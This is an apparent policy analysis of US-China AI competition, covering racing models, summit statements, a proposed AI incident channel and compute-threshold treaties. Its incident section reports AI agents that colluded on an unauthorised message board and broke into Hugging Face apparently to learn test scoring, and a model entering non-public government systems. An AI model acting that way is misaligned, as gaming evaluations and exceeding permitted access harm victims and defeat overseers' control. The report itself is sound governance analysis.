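Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up more than 330 people for a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but added to their own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the researchers' regressions. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead were significantly more likely to choose the safe option in one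 of the two fullest analyses but not in the other. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' original hypotheses had failed. A player risking a small payment is also a poor stand-in for a government, so the experiment is only weak evidence about states.

### More teams and more information

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. It has the following assumptions:

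- Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

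The teams settle on safety levels at which none can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ is at least *en*.

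Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

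More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all make the race more dangerous in this model. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.5 ahead with an enmity of 1 takes only half the possible precautions, because taking more would make it worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake it.

Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

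In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Information about rivals can also keep a state from racing out of a mistaken belief that it is behind. The United States made that mistake in the late 1950s, when it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union but was ahead.

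This is an argument for inspections that confirm whether a state is keeping to a limit without showing how close its laboratories are to the next breakthrough, but it is not a good argument against inspection in general.

### Six obstacles and how to recognise them

| Obstacle | Sign that it is the real problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of relative loss | A government would cheat even on an honest rival | Penalties, or limits on things that give nobody an advantage |
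| Secrecy | It accepts the limit but refuses the inspection | Checks that expose less |
| Distrust | It would comply if it were sure of the other side | Small reciprocal steps |
| Company power | It agrees but can't make its companies comply | Domestic law and technical staff |
| Domestic politics | Officials reach a deal that leaders won't defend at home | A narrow deal that looks like a gain |
| Dependence on US compute | Other states support limits but won't press Washington | Acting as a group |

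**Fear of relative loss** makes racing alone look more rewarding. According to the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), rival powers are competing for AI that would give one country an advantage the other could not match. A government that believes this will accept a lot of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

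The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that this fear can fade when racing becomes expensive. Anton Leicht points out in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval race continued for four years after the First World War, until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Neither condition holds for AI, since investment is still growing and neither side thinks it has enough.

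**Secrecy** affects whether a state will sign at all. In the game above, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 4 and no agreement is worth 2. If letting inspectors in would expose secrets worth more than 2 to a state, it is better off without an agreement, even one that both sides would keep. Chatham House says China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (a trained model's parameters) and training processes. Leicht thinks both powers have this problem, which seems right, as American laboratories guard their weights just as closely. He adds that even a model's size or the compute used to train it may be worth hiding. Better verification methods could expose fewer secrets, but Leicht says progress so far has made checking technically possible without making it acceptable to suspicious governments.

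**Distrust** includes the fear that the other side will leave a deal, as well as the fear that it will cheat. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had inspections, and Leicht says that Iran mostly complied, but the United States left in 2018 after a change of president. Chatham House adds that the United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate agreements. China could therefore believe that an American promise was sincere and still doubt that it would outlast the next election. Inspections don't help with this problem. A deal that gives both sides their benefits early, in small steps, would help more, because neither would lose much if the other left.

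**Company power** matters because a government can only promise what it can make its companies do. Chatham House says that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions about AI development, and governments often can't test the companies' models independently. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

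Not everyone in the industry opposes limits, though. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

**Domestic politics** can block a deal that both governments have already signed. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. For AI, American public opinion may not be the barrier. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the Trump administration has tied its economic policy to rapid AI growth and has tried to stop US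 states from regulating AI, so it would find it hard to accept regulation through an agreement with China.

**Dependence on US compute** keeps middle powers quiet. Leicht expects them to avoid any process led by China for fear of losing access to American chips and models. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control a stage of the chip supply chain that the United States can't replace quickly, so he overstates the case when he says that middle powers have no leverage over the great powers. But these three countries also rely on American protection, so using that leverage against Washington would be a serious risk for them.

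Leicht's better evidence comes from the US plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, yet neither India nor the EU fought it as hard as he would have expected. He concludes that their diplomats had not understood how much was at stake.

### What Trump and Xi said at Shenzhen

The two leaders spoke about AI on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the other leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he vowed to block any "globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), drawing on White House pool reports, says the United States opposes "any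 form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for all AI.) Trump's objection might leave room for a deal between two governments if it covers only "globalist" rules, but would not leave much if it covers all "robust" ones.

Xi said that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

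Trump's position looks like a mixture of domestic politics and fear of relative loss, but Xi's statement doesn't show that China wants limits. He committed China to nothing, since he named no limit it would accept and offered no inspections. China also has much less compute, so it would gain if the United States slowed down, whether or not Xi is worried about losing control of AI. He could therefore have made the same statement sincerely or as a tactic.

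The leaders may also be closer than their speeches suggest. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish such guardrails. Neither Xinhua nor, according to EconoTimes, the foreign ministry describes a specific mechanism, so the leaders probably just agreed to keep talking. The agreement also came days after Washington moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which can hardly have reassured China.

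### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits won't remove these obstacles, and that rapid progress may be possible only once the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore. They think an AI crisis, such as frozen financial markets or a system that escapes human control, would force governments to decide quickly and make it harder for anyone to block a deal. They don't want a crisis, but they think governments should prepare for one by drafting treaties, giving safety institutes emergency powers and building tools to shut models down.

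Some past crises have led governments to adopt new rules or strengthen institutions. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and a new set of international bank rules, Basel III. The WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led to stronger national cyber authorities. But a crisis doesn't always lead to coordination. The world's response to COVID-19 was disjointed, even though the pandemic was a far larger disaster than WannaCry.

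The successful cases also involved little temptation, because no government could get ahead of its rivals by letting its own banks fail or its own reactors melt down. In the two-state game, suppose that a crisis reduces the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. If racing alone is worth 3, each state now needs to be only 50% confident that the other will hold back, instead of two-thirds. If racing alone is worth 5, each state still does better by racing, however confident it is in the other. A crisis would solve the temptation problem only if it convinced governments that racing is dangerous even for the winner. An AI that escaped from its own developer might do that, whereas a terrorist attack planned with AI might lead only to an agreement to keep AI away from terrorists.

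The smaller shocks of 2026 have had modest results. OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot". By the end of September the White House Accord was in place, and Washington had taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. The break-in may or may not have contributed to either, and neither limits what anyone can build. Waiting for a larger shock is risky, because a crisis serious enough to change governments' minds might be one they can't recover from.

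Leicht is more pessimistic and considers treaties made in advance nearly impossible. Besides the obstacles above, he stresses that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU AI Act began as technical consumer-market legislation and almost failed when AI became a major political issue, because senior politicians reopened what their officials had agreed. He expects leaders to react to events with narrow deals, made in a hurry at emergency summits. He warns that politics also overrode expert advice in the making of the Treaty of Versailles.

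Leicht overstates parts of his argument. He says the United States needs little from other countries on AI because it can regulate its own companies. That is true of harm from American models, but no American law can stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own model. The Iran deal, his model for reactive agreements, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only a disaster brings governments together, because governments reached it before Iran had a bomb. Leicht counts it as reactive because everyone already understood what nuclear weapons could do. So governments may be able to agree on AI without a catastrophe, if they come to share a clear enough picture of what one would be like.

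The more hopeful reply is that international regimes grow from narrow technical steps. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as cases where states began with practical measures and built on them. It finds that governments already worry about the same four dangers from AI: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

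This approach is promising where cheating brings no advantage. Neither government gains if a terrorist gets a pathogen design, so an agreement to prevent that needs some trust but few penalties. It is much less clear that a successful agreement of this kind would lead to limits on how capable a model either country may build, where the temptation to cheat is greatest. COVID-19 gives further reason for doubt, because decades of cooperation on disease surveillance did not produce a coordinated response when states had to make sacrifices.

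Nuclear safety appears in both arguments, as an example of crisis in one and of gradual growth in the other, and both descriptions are partly right. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost 30 years when Chernobyl exploded, so governments had somewhere to negotiate. Similarly, negotiators had been discussing a test ban for four years before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after it. A crisis seems to help most when governments have already built an institution or done much of the negotiating.

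### What one company's restraint buys

A country or company could also slow down alone, to gain time or to encourage others. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

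The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this is probably a slight underestimate. Even so, each week of delay to the training run postpones them by less than half a day, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

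Waiting periods do better in the group's model. If companies kept to the 14-day version throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The estimates are highly uncertain, and the two posts' agreement is weak evidence because both use the same model. None of these measures comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in an earlier essay, hoped pacing might gain.

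Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing the race.

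China's response to an American pause depends largely on which game it thinks it is playing. If Beijing is mainly afraid of being left behind by a rival that won't stop, a pause could give it the confidence to stop too. If it mainly wants to win the race, or is in the position of Roussel and colleagues' laggard, it would use the pause to catch up. Anthropic's delay can't show which is true, because it is one company's decision and two or three days is too short for Beijing to infer much from.

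## Setting up a US-China channel for AI incidents

An incident channel is a line of communication that governments agree to use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. It is one of the few AI measures that neither the United States nor China would gain much by cheating on. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California and started attacking computers in Shanghai, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an American attack and strike back, which would leave both countries worse off. A warning from Washington could prevent that without slowing either country's AI development.

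The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December, they had published almost nothing about how it would work, and there was no public sign that it was operating.

### The talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow, and neither side could check the other's compliance. But both governments published it, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

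In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer proposed a channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng when they met in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans suggested each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing has consistently wanted to revisit them. The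 Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans would also ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats, but neither government has mentioned that idea in its account of what they agreed.

Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that He and Bessent had led a "first dialogue" on AI, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. It took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says follow-up work will stay there. A quarrel over tariffs might therefore interrupt the AI talks too.

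The leaders confirmed the plan at their Washington summit that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list gives no other details about the channel.

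The American wording is nearly the same as the Chinese, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", and gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November instead of "in" November. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term, but China's own list does not use it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how easily two governments can describe the same conversation differently.

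The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, and neither government has explained how the two would work together. An incident in which an AI agent disrupted a radar station would presumably fall under both.

### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. A week after Bessent's statement, the governments still had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China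 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November.

Since then, neither government appears to have announced that a round took place. American officials might count the Shenzhen talks as one, given what Bessent said beforehand. But in September the Chinese government named the people who had led the dialogue, and it published nothing similar in November.

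China's published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also contain little about AI. Besides Xi's call to keep AI under human control, the fuller Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Neither this version nor Xinhua's English one mentions the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

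Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the others, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

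These versions would lead to different rules. Suppose a drone chooses and attacks a single truck during a battle that a general ordered. The first version seems to require a person to take part in the decision to attack the truck. The others might not, because attacking one truck is hardly a major operation and a human had already launched the battle. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean approving every strike or only switching the system on.

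Xi's remark about human control is compatible with all of these versions but doesn't confirm any of them. Until China publishes something similar, the understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could settle the wording there.

### What earlier crisis lines achieved

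During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It carried typed text rather than voice, which gave each side an exact record and time to translate. Operators tested the line every hour.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other guesses at its cause.

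The hotline agreement did not list the events that either side had to report. Eight years later, in a separate 1971 agreement, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a nuclear war. The side whose weapon it was also had to try to make it harmless. Washington and Beijing can therefore reasonably open a line before they agree on a full definition of an AI incident, provided they agree on one in less than eight years.

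The **Incidents at Sea agreement** of 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement set rules for ships operating close together and barred them from simulating attacks on each other. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. This let officers who understood ships settle most complaints before politicians became involved. American and Chinese AI engineers have no comparable meeting about incidents.

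The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Their staff work around the clock and mostly handle routine notices, such as advance warnings of missile launches. These notices keep operators in practice and show that the equipment works. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but nobody can be sure it changed what Russia did.

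China has sometimes not answered American calls during a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to find Chinese officials who would take their calls. The two militaries set up a telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Beijing had also suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

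The silence has at least two plausible causes. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before their leaders have settled on a position, and Beijing seems to withhold contact to show displeasure. Better equipment would fix neither problem. Alerts that did not require a conversation would probably help more. A duty officer could have standing permission to acknowledge a written message, without commenting on it, while more senior officials decided what to say.

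### What the two governments still have to decide

The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist but have not publicly settled any of the choices in the table. The last column gives one workable option for each.

| Choice | What officials have said in public | A workable option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | "National security events" in the US proposal, later "serious" incidents | An AI agent entering outside computers without permission |
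| Who sends and receives | Bessent and He led the first talks; nobody named for the channel | A desk on each side, staffed day and night |
| How fast | Promptly, with no deadline | A first alert within hours, details later |
| What evidence to share | Nothing | What the other side needs to recognise the activity |
| What to keep secret | Nothing | Model weights, training methods and unpatched security flaws |
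| What the receiver must do | Nothing | Acknowledge, investigate and reply |
| How to test the line | Nothing | Daily test messages and a yearly exercise |

Treasury and trade officials negotiated the channel, but they are not an obvious choice to run a desk that must read technical alerts at any hour. The State Department's risk reduction centre already has duty officers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has people who test models. China would have to name a counterpart with enough authority to reach its leaders and its laboratories. Keeping the desk outside the trade consultations would give it a better chance of surviving a trade dispute, although Beijing could still suspend it.

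A faster alert is likely to be less accurate, because in the first hours a government may not know whether an AI agent or a human hacker is responsible. The first alert could be very short, giving the time, the systems affected, how confident the sender is and when it will send an update. Just Security's proposed limit of 24 to 48 hours for sharing data between safety institutes would suit the update better than the first alert.

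**Evidence** can be useful without revealing much. If an agent has broken into a company's servers, the receiver needs to know which internet addresses the attack came from and what it looks like, but doesn't need the model's weights. The sender also shouldn't describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, since the receiver could use it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even those. Merely sending an alert shows something about what the sender's models can do when they go wrong.

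**The receiver's duties** are the least developed part. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could therefore still look like an attack. The receiver should at least acknowledge the alert. The governments could also agree to ask questions through the channel before they retaliate, though no state would promise to do nothing while an attack continued.

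A government could also abuse the channel by launching a deliberate cyberattack and then sending an alert that blames a runaway agent. Requiring the sender to help stop the agent, much like the 1971 duty to make a weapon harmless, could partly address this. The sender would have to shut down the computers the agent runs on or share ways to block it, and its excuse would become less believable if the attack continued. This requirement wouldn't expose a sender that attacked once and then stopped.

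### Would the Hugging Face break-in have triggered a warning?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

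Another case that summer occurred in June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

The table shows whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing about each incident under four possible thresholds. The last column is a hypothetical case in which the July agents broke into a laboratory in Shanghai instead.

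| Threshold for a warning to China | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare | Shanghai laboratory (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender judges it a national security event | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| It does known harm in China | No | No | Only if there was damage |
| China could mistake it for an attack | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| An AI agent enters outside computers without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

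The American proposal comes closest to the top row, but it would probably not have led to an alert about the clearest warning of the year. The victim was a private company, so officials could honestly have concluded that national security was not at stake. They would also have had reasons to prefer that conclusion, since sending an alert would have revealed to a rival that a leading American laboratory had lost control of its agents.

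A warning could still have been useful to China. Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face and could have checked that nobody had altered their files. Chinese laboratories that run similar tests could have looked for the same behaviour in their own agents.

The threshold in the bottom row is therefore the most useful of the four, and it is easier to apply because nobody has to judge what is serious. It needs some limits so that a chatbot guessing one password does not trigger an alert. Going by the two OpenAI cases, it might produce a handful of alerts a year, which two small offices could handle, though the number would grow as companies run more agents. The governments could send most of these alerts as routine notices within a few days, as they do with missile notifications, and keep the urgent line for incidents that reach the other country or look like an attack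 on it.

Both cases are American, partly because OpenAI disclosed them. Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents that they did not disclose. If the United States sent every alert and China sent none, an American president would find the arrangement hard to defend, so the Chinese government would need a way to learn about incidents at its own companies and be willing to admit them.

The American government could also be slow to find out. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. If a company took the full 15 days, an alert to Beijing would be more than two weeks late even if Washington sent it within an hour of finding out. A deadline for the channel would therefore achieve little unless companies had to tell their own government much sooner.

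## Writing limits on AI development that can be checked

An incident channel gives warning of an AI system that has already gone wrong, while a limit on development is meant to stop anyone from building such a system. Governments will find a limit harder to accept than a channel, because each gives up something it might want and will need proof that its rival is doing the same.

The need to check limits rules out many that sound sensible. Most people would agree that nobody should build an AI that humans can't control, but inspectors can't measure control the way they can count the chips in a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would prefer to restrict dangerous AI directly, but they settle for limits on compute because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough.

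### What the main proposals would limit

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who joins | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Development of large models | Safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | Must include the US and China | No end date |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft | Large training runs, some research and unmonitored chips | A fixed amount of compute | Led by the US and China, open to all | When superintelligence can be built safely |
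| Call for red lines | Dangerous uses and behaviour, still to be defined | Crossing a line | All governments | Left to negotiators |
| Certification agency | Trade in AI products | A country fails to meet safety standards | Any country that enforces the trade rules | A standing scheme |
| Joint laboratory | Large training runs anywhere else | An amount of compute, or a level of risk | Varies | In one version, bans end once safety controls are adequate |

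*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a **conditional treaty**. National AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and test every model above it during training. If they weren't convinced the risk was acceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models.

Nobody knows how to run such tests reliably. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of biology knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but passing doesn't show that it could help a novice make a weapon. The institutes would therefore have a lot of discretion. Security clearances might also prevent each institute from testing other countries' models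 in depth, so China would have to trust an American institute's judgment that an American model was safe.

**MIRI**, a Californian non-profit, leaves much less to judgement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods is catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits for the institute:

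- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Existing models may keep running, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The ban is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. The agreement might last for decades. A member could leave on 12 months' notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It is hard to imagine either superpower doing that.

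The **red lines** proposal is much less developed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters include former heads of state and Nobel laureates, calls on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. The agreement itself would define the lines, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. To help enforce red lines, their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* suggests making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's AI regulations. This could restrain a country that wants to export AI, but it would do little about a model that an army kept for its own use.

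OpenAI has proposed something similar for companies. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company wants laboratories to cap how far AI surpasses human abilities and to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The cap could loosen as safety methods improve. To use this idea, governments would need a way to measure the gap between AI and human abilities that both American and Chinese testers accept.

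Robert Trager and others propose an **international agency** that would certify whole countries instead of individual models. Its members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Other researchers want a **joint laboratory** with a monopoly on the largest training runs. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's version, in which only the joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP and no one, including the laboratory, could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

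A joint international laboratory would reduce the temptation to race, since its members would share what it built. But an AI that escaped from it would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a company, and Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their treaty.

### Turning a threshold into chips

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

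A chip that can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds). Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,000 of these chips.

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. The newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. At 40% utilisation, one B200 performs 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so about 14,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

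| Threshold (FLOP) | Who has proposed or used it | Chips at H100 speed for 90 days | B200s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 1 | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 32 | 14 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues; Trager and others | 320 | 140 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU AI Act | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order | 32,000 | 14,000 |

The thresholds trigger different requirements. Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, only required developers to report to the government, while the EU imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the lowest threshold, which one H100 could reach in 29 days.

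A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. A government could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was secretly completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three months. It could be much less confident about a 10²⁴ FLOP run, which takes 320 chips for three months or about 80 for a year.

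Scher and colleagues therefore add a second rule, requiring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming they use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double their maximum speed, and achieve 50% of that maximum.

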